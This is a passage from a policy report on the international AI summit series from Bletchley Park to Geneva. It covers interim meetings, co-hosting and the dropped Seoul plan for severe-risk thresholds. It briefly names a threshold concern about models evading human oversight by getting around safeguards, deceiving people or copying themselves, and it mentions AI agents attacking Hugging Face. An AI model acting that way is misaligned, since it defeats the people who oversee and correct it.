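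In its summary as chair, the UK government listed eight topics, mostly ambitious policies, that participants wanted to come back to in Korea and France. Some had suggested putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Others wanted developers to prove models safe before release, at least above a certain level of ability, or wanted governments to test models during training. Ministers can't settle questions like these in an afternoon, so a smaller working meeting before the next summit made sense.

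### How the interim meeting became a summit

The Seoul summit kept the video format only for the leaders. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired their session on 21 May. The next day Donelan and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, hosted the digital ministers in person, as the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* had announced.

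Expectations for the Seoul summit were low. GZERO Media's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul* called it a mini summit and an interim meeting before a longer one in France. Attendance and news coverage were lower than at Bletchley Park, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Companies sent lawyers rather than chief executives, according to *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* by IFOW, a British research institute on work.

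But the participants in Seoul did much more than review progress. The company commitments and the leaders' statement on a network of institutes were both made during those two days. Donelan called the agreements the start of "Phase Two" of the AI safety agenda in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In their declaration, as published by the Australian government, the leaders looked forward to "our third gathering" in France, so they were already counting Seoul as the second.

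Not everyone has since counted Seoul as a full summit. A RUSI commentary calls it the "Seoul Interim AI Safety Summit". In September 2026 Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the Geneva summit, listed the previous hosts as Britain, France and India, leaving out South Korea, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He was comparing Switzerland with bigger countries, though, and may have shortened the list.

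When the interim meeting became a summit, nobody scheduled another interim meeting to replace it. This would have mattered little if the summits had stayed six months apart, as CSIS says participants at Bletchley Park intended, but the gaps have grown each time.

### What co-hosting did for continuity

Velasco and colleagues say joint hosting provides "built-in continuity" but requires more coordination and risks deadlock if the hosts disagree. The continuity was clear in Seoul, where the hosts kept the format and invitation list from Bletchley Park and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

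The agenda also carried over. Britain, which had asked AI companies for the promises they made at Bletchley Park, was still chairing when the hosts asked the companies to report on how they were keeping them. In a joint article before the summit, quoted by the technology news site DIGIT, Yoon and Sunak said they would ask companies "to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk". Within days, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

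South Korea's foreign ministry still held its own separate event, the AI Global Forum, at the same venue on the second day, with mostly the same participants. The Korean government also widened the main agenda to include innovation and inclusivity, and CSIS finds some merit in the criticism that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit unusual.

India co-hosted the Paris summit before holding its own, whereas Britain had co-hosted the summit that followed its own. An incoming host can learn how to run a summit, but it has no unfinished work from an earlier summit to defend. Britain did have such work in Paris, having spent months getting companies ready for the deadline, but it had no share in running the event. This may partly explain why nobody on the main stage asked for the missing frameworks.

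British co-hosting also postponed the harder test, which was whether the series could pass to a host that ran it without the founder.

### What happened in the later gaps

Officials, envoys and outside groups met in all three gaps after Seoul, but ministers didn't meet as a group.

| Gap | Official preparations | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul to Paris, about 9 months | French envoys and open working groups | envoys, officials, outside experts | material for the French themes |
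| Paris to New Delhi, 12 months | Indian working groups and preparatory events | officials, diplomats, think tanks | a nearly final declaration before the summit opened |
| New Delhi to Geneva, 16 months | Swiss delegate, "Road to Geneva" events, talks with India and the Emirates | mostly officials; some bilateral meetings at the top | Swiss priorities and possible joint projects so far |

#### Seoul to Paris

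France prepared its summit through envoys and through working groups that were open to outsiders. In such a system, according to Velasco and colleagues, each group develops its own agenda and recommendations and feeds them into the summit. This lets civil-society organizations and academics take part, and specialists can work on one subject for months. But the groups may work in isolation, and someone has to combine their results.

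The French government chose the subjects for the Paris summit. Around the time of the Seoul summit, French officials told CSIS that AI safety would be only one of five topics. Korea had planned for the interim meeting to cover France's agenda, but the meeting evidently had little influence on it.

The follow-up to Seoul took place in and near San Francisco in November 2024, when the US launched the Network of government institutes and Britain held its conference for companies writing safety frameworks. So Britain, a former host, and the US, which had not hosted a summit, followed up on Seoul's promises while France prepared the next summit's programme. An interim meeting would have put both tasks before the same people.

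#### Paris to New Delhi

India also used working groups on the themes of its programme and many smaller events. ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the regional office of an Indian think tank, counts more than twenty of these events, in places including Doha, Cape Town, Dubai and Menlo Park in California. Indian diplomats organised some of them. In January 2026, India's mission to the UN in Geneva and the think tank Carnegie India held an event on cyber threats from AI agents, and two days later the Indian embassy in Paris held one called "AI for People".

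These events took India's ideas to people who would never have been invited to a ministers' meeting, but they couldn't commit anyone to anything, and each had its own organisers and subject. The Oxford researchers behind the memo on the series also held a dialogue in New Delhi and met Indian policymakers. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* describes the group as a "neutral scientific voice", which is generous, since the group was also campaigning for a particular design of the summits.

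The diplomatic result of this period was the New Delhi Declaration. EU officials were circulating a draft almost identical to the final text six days before the summit opened, so officials had negotiated nearly all of it before leaders met.

Critics wanted better organisation as well as more meetings. According to *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, the way hosts organise the summits has "lacked coherence" and has given civil society and academics a limited role in shaping the agenda.

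#### New Delhi to Geneva

Switzerland has the longest gap between summits. Its main organiser is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes her job as steering the strategy that the Swiss cabinet has set. She has more international experience than most officials, but she is a delegate and can't settle a dispute between governments as a minister might. As of early October 2026, the gap is nearly half over, and nobody has announced a ministers' meeting for the second half.

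The "Road to Geneva" events vary a lot. One was a forum for Swiss business in Bern on 15 September, where Rösti said the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. He added that no country alone could answer the open questions about regulation.

Another was a roundtable with India in Bengaluru, which Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) describes as an official pre-summit event. The chairs were the chief operating officer of IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, and a representative of Swissnex, the Swiss network for science and innovation abroad (Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build* gives their names). They discussed data sharing, energy-efficient data centres and access to computing power, and identified areas for joint projects. Neither article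 mentions the usage statistics that companies are due to provide by the Geneva summit, though these would have been an obvious subject for the previous host and the next one to discuss.

The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, has described the hosts before and after Switzerland as partners. In February he named the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, as a partner for the Geneva summit (Hindustan Times, *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*). In October, after talks with Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi, he called India a key partner too (Free Press Journal, *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*, 2026).

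This looks like an informal troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work as a team. The G20 has a troika, and Velasco and colleagues recommended one for the AI summits. In their version, the three hosts would also plan a shared agenda for several summits. The Swiss cabinet set Geneva's priorities on its own in August, so the hosts aren't yet planning a shared agenda.

### What officials and ministers can each do

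Officials can meet often and cheaply, without having to announce anything at the end. They can spend two days going through a draft line by line or comparing testing methods, which ministers don't have time to do. They also tend to know the history, as Belgium's long-serving sherpa did in the nuclear summits.

The officials' weakness is that they need permission. Ministers can promise money or a new rule, overrule a department that objects, and ask another government or a chief executive, in front of others, why a promise is late. Their presence affects who else comes, as the lawyers in Seoul suggest. Velasco and colleagues make the related point that negotiators can use a summit's visibility to get commitments they couldn't get otherwise. So officials are more effective when a meeting with ministers is coming up. When the nuclear summits ended, the officials still had a contact group, but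 their governments' pledges lost momentum.

Setting the thresholds for severe risk that ministers discussed in Seoul requires ministers, because only they can commit their governments to the work, and specialists who can spend months doing it.

Smaller meetings also have an advantage over big summits, whoever attends. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written for the New Delhi summit, predicted that the event would be too crowded and have too many agendas to produce any meaningful agreement on international governance. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people. Chatham House recommended working out solutions in smaller settings and using the big gatherings to scale them up.

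### The Oxford proposal

In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues proposed annual summits with a "technical-ministerial" meeting between them, where experts and ministers would discuss new evidence, check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next summit. The host could hold the interim meeting at home, online or elsewhere.

The meeting would be for a core group, tentatively 15 countries and the EU, chosen by criteria such as AI capabilities and jurisdiction over leading developers. The list includes the US, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. It doesn't include Switzerland, the host of the 2027 summit, so unless the criteria changed, Switzerland would have had no seat at the meeting that prepared its summit.

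One item for the interim meeting was to be an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team has since produced something similar in its Key Updates, the first of which came out four months before the New Delhi summit, but there is no interim meeting to consider them.

Velasco and colleagues were open about the objections to meeting more often:

- It needs more administrative support, and possibly a partial secretariat.
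- It is harder for countries with small budgets and few staff.
- It can clash with other international meetings.
- A core group could create a two-tier series, and someone has to decide who belongs to it.

Interim meetings might need a secretariat to run well, which is a problem for anyone who sees them as a substitute for one. But the original Korean plan suggests a cheap version, in which two governments share the work and everyone else joins by video. Velasco and colleagues also considered a lighter model of quarterly online meetings and working groups. It would cost less but would depend on participants staying active without a major event to prepare for.

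Finding time for ministers to meet between summits has become harder. The UN's next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Geneva summit follows in June, back-to-back with AI for Good, a yearly UN gathering on practical uses of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). A small country's digital minister could spend much of that spring travelling and would not welcome another meeting. But a host could use one of these gatherings to bring ministers together for a few hours at little extra cost. Switzerland is well placed to do this because it co-hosts AI for Good.

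The case for an interim meeting is also stronger now because the summits are much further apart. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the next summit was eleven months away. The UN's scientific panel responded with a brief in September, but the summit series had no meeting where ministers could discuss the attack.

In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues renewed the proposal with a slightly different aim, asking for "complementary technical meetings" so that the growing public side of the summits doesn't crowd out work on frontier AI. The update's summary doesn't mention ministers. That may only be for brevity, but a meeting of officials is probably more realistic than one of ministers. Geneva will be mainly a ministers' meeting, and a second one midway between summits could easily turn into another summit, as happened in Seoul. The US has also been more willing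 to take part in the Network's technical work than in political texts.

The two-tier objection is harder to answer, because a core group of 16 would leave out most of the 91 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration. Technical meetings reduce this problem a little, since they can publish their papers and leave the decisions to the full summit.

### Intersessional meetings and the four tests

Participants at Bletchley Park agreed to hold one interim meeting, with a target of six months. It took place nearly three weeks after that target, which is close enough to count as on time. No later host promised an interim meeting.

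The signatories in Paris commended the Seoul summit, but neither France nor India repeated the idea of an interim meeting. Switzerland has done more than either country to involve the hosts before and after it, though mostly through bilateral work.

No one outside the host government has a duty to call a meeting between summits or a budget for one. Two governments shared the work in Seoul, and each later host ran the official preparations for its own summit, though think tanks paid for some of the surrounding events. If Switzerland did nothing until June 2027, no other government would be responsible for stepping in.

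The fourth test is whether the meetings set the following summit a new task. Seoul did this very well, with company frameworks and an expert report both due by Paris. Later preparations have contributed only to the summit they were for. Geneva could change that. Swiss officials say they want to establish "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance, according to the Indian news site Rediff, but they haven't explained what these would be. Agreeing on a date for officials to meet between Geneva and the Emirates summit would be a modest start, and the Emirates' consent would matter most.

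## Which promises were dropped, and who kept the record?

The clearest case of a dropped promise is one that governments made. On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to develop proposals, in time for the Paris summit, on the point at which the risks from frontier AI become severe. No proposals from these governments are public, and the Paris statement doesn't mention the plan.

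### What the ministers planned

Near its end, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) sets out a plan for ministers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. The ministers set themselves "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, which is weaker than a promise to agree on anything.

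The ministers named two dangers. One was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that could evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. For the second danger they included a model's "propensity" as well as its capability, so a threshold would also have to cover what a model tends to do.

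The proposals had to define "meaningfully." Almost any chatbot can explain some chemistry, so governments needed to agree on how much help is too much, for whom, and compared with what. Companies have answered these questions separately. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, compare their models with tools from different years.

The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics, but they chose no lead country, set up no group and fixed no date for a first draft. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, came closest to volunteering, promising in a UK government press release that Britain would "continue to play the leading role on the global stage" in these discussions. Her government left office six weeks later, though its successor carried on with some of the work.

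Other accounts made the plan sound firmer than it was. According to the same press release, countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", a phrase the ministers hadn't used. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks* (2024), an entry in an online database of digital policy, classifies the plan as a "design requirement". A reader of the entry could easily think AI developers had a new rule to follow.

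### What the OECD and Britain produced

The OECD came closest to doing the promised work. In the summer of 2024 it opened a consultation, announced in *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and cited the Seoul summit as one of its reasons. The ministers' statement hadn't given the OECD this job, and ten of the 27 countries aren't OECD members. The OECD asked, among other things, whether computing power is a good basis for thresholds and what should happen when a system exceeds one. Forty-five participants contributed.

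The OECD also surveyed experts, together with researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report that 166 of the 379 people they invited took part in September and October 2024. The participants rated 98 statements about thresholds, which Schuett and colleagues divided into four main kinds:

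- A training compute threshold is an amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10²⁵ operations.
- A capability threshold combines what a model can do with whether its safeguards are good enough.
- A red line is a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

The participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose publicly when a model exceeds one. They disagreed about the role of computing power, how to justify a particular threshold, and how many levels there should be. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. Schuett and colleagues admit that they never asked about this directly, so their survey may have implied that thresholds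 are desirable.

These results would have been a good starting point for the ministers' proposals, but they are opinions about how to set thresholds and contain no threshold that a government could adopt. According to OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Summary* (2025), the researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024, three months before the Paris summit. The full paper came out in August 2025, six months after it.

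Britain contributed a two-hour session with the OECD on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The event page, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ministers' Seoul plan as one reason for the session. The speakers included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the British institute, as well as a nuclear safety specialist and an aerospace engineer.

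Much of the discussion was about whether AI could copy older industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing can have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour. Regulators can use this figure because aviation has long records of accidents and an aircraft has one main use. Frontier models are new, change quickly and have many uses, so nobody has the data to estimate their risks in the same way. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

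The organisers' summary, OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with open questions, such as how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and gives an address at the British technology ministry for anyone working on them. It doesn't mention the ministers' plan. It says the discussions in Paris had "started this urgent process", though ministers had announced about nine months earlier that they would do the same work.

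### Did Paris take it up?

The Paris summit addressed it only in an official side event. The chair of the French programme's safety working group helped introduce the session, but it was held on a campus outside the city, and the organisers didn't present a proposal for ministers to consider.

The summit statement does not mention thresholds. The signatories noted the "voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits, a phrase that could loosely include the ministers' plan, and promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks to reliable information. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes the EU and 21 of the 27 countries that had agreed to the plan in Seoul.

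Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary in an AI policy newsletter, says the summit ignored Seoul's promises on thresholds "entirely". This is a little unfair to the organisers of the side event but accurate about the statement.

The US may have had some influence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary cites a Times report that the US had insisted on a statement that didn't mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. But the final text mentions both the UN and the environment, so the US evidently didn't decide its contents, and it refused to sign. A more likely explanation is that no government had a draft on thresholds to defend. The French hosts had little interest in adding the subject.

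They could have used a plan that was already public. *AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed that governments in Paris adopt rough interim thresholds and improve them over time. The thresholds would combine a limit on computing power with limits on a model's ability to help make biological agents, copy itself or improve its own code. CFG pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus when data are scarce.

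Interim thresholds like these would have covered most of what the ministers had asked for. But the same plan called on every participating country to create an AI regulator by the end of 2025, which the US was never likely to accept. A government that liked the thresholds could still have proposed them separately.

### Why the companies did better

Very different groups were responsible for the four main tasks that came out of Seoul. AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ministers agreed their plan the next day. Only about half of the companies met the deadline, but outsiders could at least count how many did.

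| Task from the Seoul summit | Who had to do it | What had to appear | Result by the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | each named company | a published document | 10 or 11 of 20 companies |
| Full safety report | Bengio's team, with a British secretariat | a published report | out 12 days before |
| Guidelines for safety testing | government institutes | guidelines, with no date | two joint tests, no guidelines yet |
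| Thresholds for severe risk | 27 governments and the EU together | proposals "for consideration" | none public |

Outsiders could check the frameworks because the companies had promised to publish them and Britain had published the companies' names. When METR made its list, a company that had published nothing was easy to spot. No single government could be late with the thresholds, because none had promised to write anything by itself. The governments may have exchanged drafts in private, but they had no duty to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether they tried and failed or never began.

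The ministers also had a harder task than the companies, because 27 governments had to agree on a subject that divided the experts, while a company can write its framework without its competitors' agreement. Even with a good secretariat, the ministers might have had only a discussion paper ready for Paris.

Three weeks before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the credibility of the series depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley Park and Seoul. They wanted progress updates on three: the company frameworks, the safety report and the Network. Their list omits the governments' plan on thresholds, although they published the paper through the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Jonas Schuett had led the survey on thresholds.

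### Promises from Paris and New Delhi

France also asked companies for promises, including one on AI at work. Under the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), companies agreed to measure their own progress. An international working group would propose a short list of indicators by September 2025, and the companies' first self-assessments could then form a joint report for the G7 summit that France was due to host in 2026.

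On 11 February 2026, a year after the Paris summit, the French social ministries held a conference in Paris to review what the summit had started on AI and work. *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), published by Arborus, a non-profit that took part, includes the programme. The programme lists a session on responsible AI in companies, with speakers from firms such as Schneider Electric and EDF, but no item on the pledge or its indicators. The working group may have reported elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that it missed its deadline. But the conference was the obvious place to present the indicators, five months after they were due and a few months before the G7 summit.

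The Paris statement listed four later meetings where its signatories would "follow up on our commitments": a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Thailand, the World AI Conference and AI for Good. It didn't list the next summit in the series, although the host, India, had co-hosted Paris. Other organisations run the four meetings and set their own agendas, so no organiser had to include the Paris promises. The declaration from India's summit didn't mention those promises.

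Some of the work begun in Paris did continue. The signatories had planned a network of observatories, research bodies that study how AI changes jobs. OECD's *AI Work labs* (2026) describes the network as a voluntary platform that brings together publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit groups. At the February conference, officials from the International Labour Organization (ILO), Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and France had nearly two hours to report on the network's first year. Britain sent an official from its technology ministry even though it had refused to sign the Paris statement.

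A related network of workplace "labs", also created at the summit, published its first annual report the day before the conference, in the OECD's *AI@Work Labs* (2026). Both networks depend on organisations with permanent staff, such as the OECD, the ILO and the French research institute Inria. The OECD gave the thresholds some of the same support, but no ministry organised a day for governments to report on them.

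It is too early to say which of New Delhi's promises will be dropped. The companies' usage statistics are due at the Geneva summit in June 2027. Much of the rest has no date or only invites voluntary cooperation, so it could be dropped without anyone noticing.

### Where the documents are

The summit texts are fairly easy to find, mostly because governments and universities that didn't host the summits keep copies. Two universities in Tokyo run an international relations database that includes the full ministers' statement from Seoul, which they took from a Japanese ministry. The Australian government has a copy of the Seoul texts, and the Canadian prime minister's site has the Paris statement, with 60 signatories listed, one fewer than CSIS counted.

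The hosts' own pages are ageing. The British press release on thresholds carries the same Sunak-government label as the summary of the first summit, so a visitor might wonder whether the present government still supports the plan. In July 2026, 17 months after the summit closed, the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* still described the event as "to be held". These pages are useful for finding out what governments agreed, but not what they did afterwards.

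No host appears to have published a full review of earlier commitments. The texts from Seoul and Paris praise the earlier summits without reviewing their promises individually. The closest thing to an official review, the French conference, covered only the work strand of France's own summit. South Korea's review of pledges at the 2012 nuclear security summit went much further.

### The Partnership on AI's pledge

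Outside groups have kept the only records, mostly of the promises that interest them. METR and the Midas Project tracked the company frameworks, but nobody has published a similar list for governments.

The Partnership on AI has promised a broader record. It is a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, and it now has more than 150 partner organisations. In *Building Momentum*, published a week after the New Delhi summit, it pledged to track progress on the commitments from all four summits so that it could state what participants had agreed at each one "and exactly where we stand on implementation". It also planned regular online meetings to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

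The same article shows why someone needs to do this. It credits the New Delhi Declaration with emphasizing usage data and AI in many languages, but those were the subjects of separate company commitments announced at the same summit. It also places the first summit in London. These are small errors by well-informed people a week after the event, and such details will only get harder to check.

In July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced the Global AI Progress Hub, an online record where organisations will describe their actions and progress, and a separate annual report that will assess whether those actions are having any effect. The hub "will begin to track" actions from international summits and will open to the public in spring 2027. As of early October 2026, seven months after the pledge, the Partnership has not published a list of summit commitments.

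Spring 2027 is good timing if the organisation keeps to it, because ministers and journalists could use the hub just before the Geneva summit in June. The main doubt is about the method, since Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes the hub as a place where organisations share their own actions. Early contributors included BBC StoryWorks and a project of the think tank New America, neither of which made promises at the summits.

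A record that depends on voluntary submissions works well for promises that someone is keeping. But no organisation will submit an entry on the Seoul thresholds, since no organisation was responsible for them. To catch cases like this, the Partnership on AI would have to start from the summit texts, list every promise, and mark the ones on which it had heard nothing. The annual report might do this, but the announcement includes no commitment to do so.

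Because the organisation is close to the companies, they may give it information that they wouldn't give to a critical watchdog. But it would have to report on partners that missed their deadlines, and it gets some of the project's money from partners.

### A missing memory, or a useful way to forget?

The lost promises are good evidence for giving the series a permanent office. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues argue that the next phase should focus on making the series a more mature institution, with a more durable secretariat and an agenda that hosts coordinate. In the case of the thresholds, a secretariat could have asked governments in autumn 2024 who was writing the first draft, then given France either a draft or an explanation of why there wasn't one.

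The Global Partnership on AI is an intergovernmental group that joined forces with the OECD in 2024. In the OECD's *GPAI Council meeting co-chairs summary statement 2026* (2026), ministers welcomed updates from the secretariat on the group's current projects. Regular updates make it harder for a project to disappear unnoticed, but they don't guarantee a frank account, because the secretariat is reporting on work it supports and the ministers mainly praised what they heard.

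Others would say that a loose series of summits should be free to drop promises. A host that had to report on every earlier promise would have less time for new problems, and some promises deserve to lapse. Ó hÉigeartaigh regretted what happened in Paris, but he thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley Park's goals, because he expected a confused mixture of subjects and weak agreements on all of them. He wanted the governments with the most expertise to handle severe risks in separate, more technical talks. On this view, thresholds belong with the government institutes, and a summit of 90 countries loses little by leaving thresholds out.

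Before the Paris summit, Velasco warned in *The AI Summit Series* that commitments on many different topics would pile up until participants struggled to keep track of them. She proposed narrowing the focus to advanced AI and setting up joint working groups that would continue from one summit to the next. Organisers could add, merge or remove groups, so the series could still drop a subject, but only if someone decided to.

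The weak point in the case for forgetting old promises is that the Paris signatories dropped the plan for thresholds without explaining why. Governments had a respectable reason to postpone the thresholds, since the experts in the OECD's survey disagreed on how to set them. If the signatories had given that reason, others could have argued with it or returned to the subject when the evidence improved. The plan was still relevant, as the 2026 edition of the safety report listed growing concern about biological weapons, one of the two dangers the ministers had named. The separate technical talks haven't filled the gap either, because the Network's guidance covers how to test models but doesn't define how much risk is too much.

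The observatories on AI and work are evidence against the other side, because they survived a change of host even though the series had no secretariat. They needed an existing organisation to look after them and a ministry that wanted the results. The OECD could have looked after the thresholds in the same way, as it had already run the consultation and the survey. If the ministers in Seoul had asked it for a draft before Paris, they would probably have had something to discuss, though perhaps not something they could all accept.
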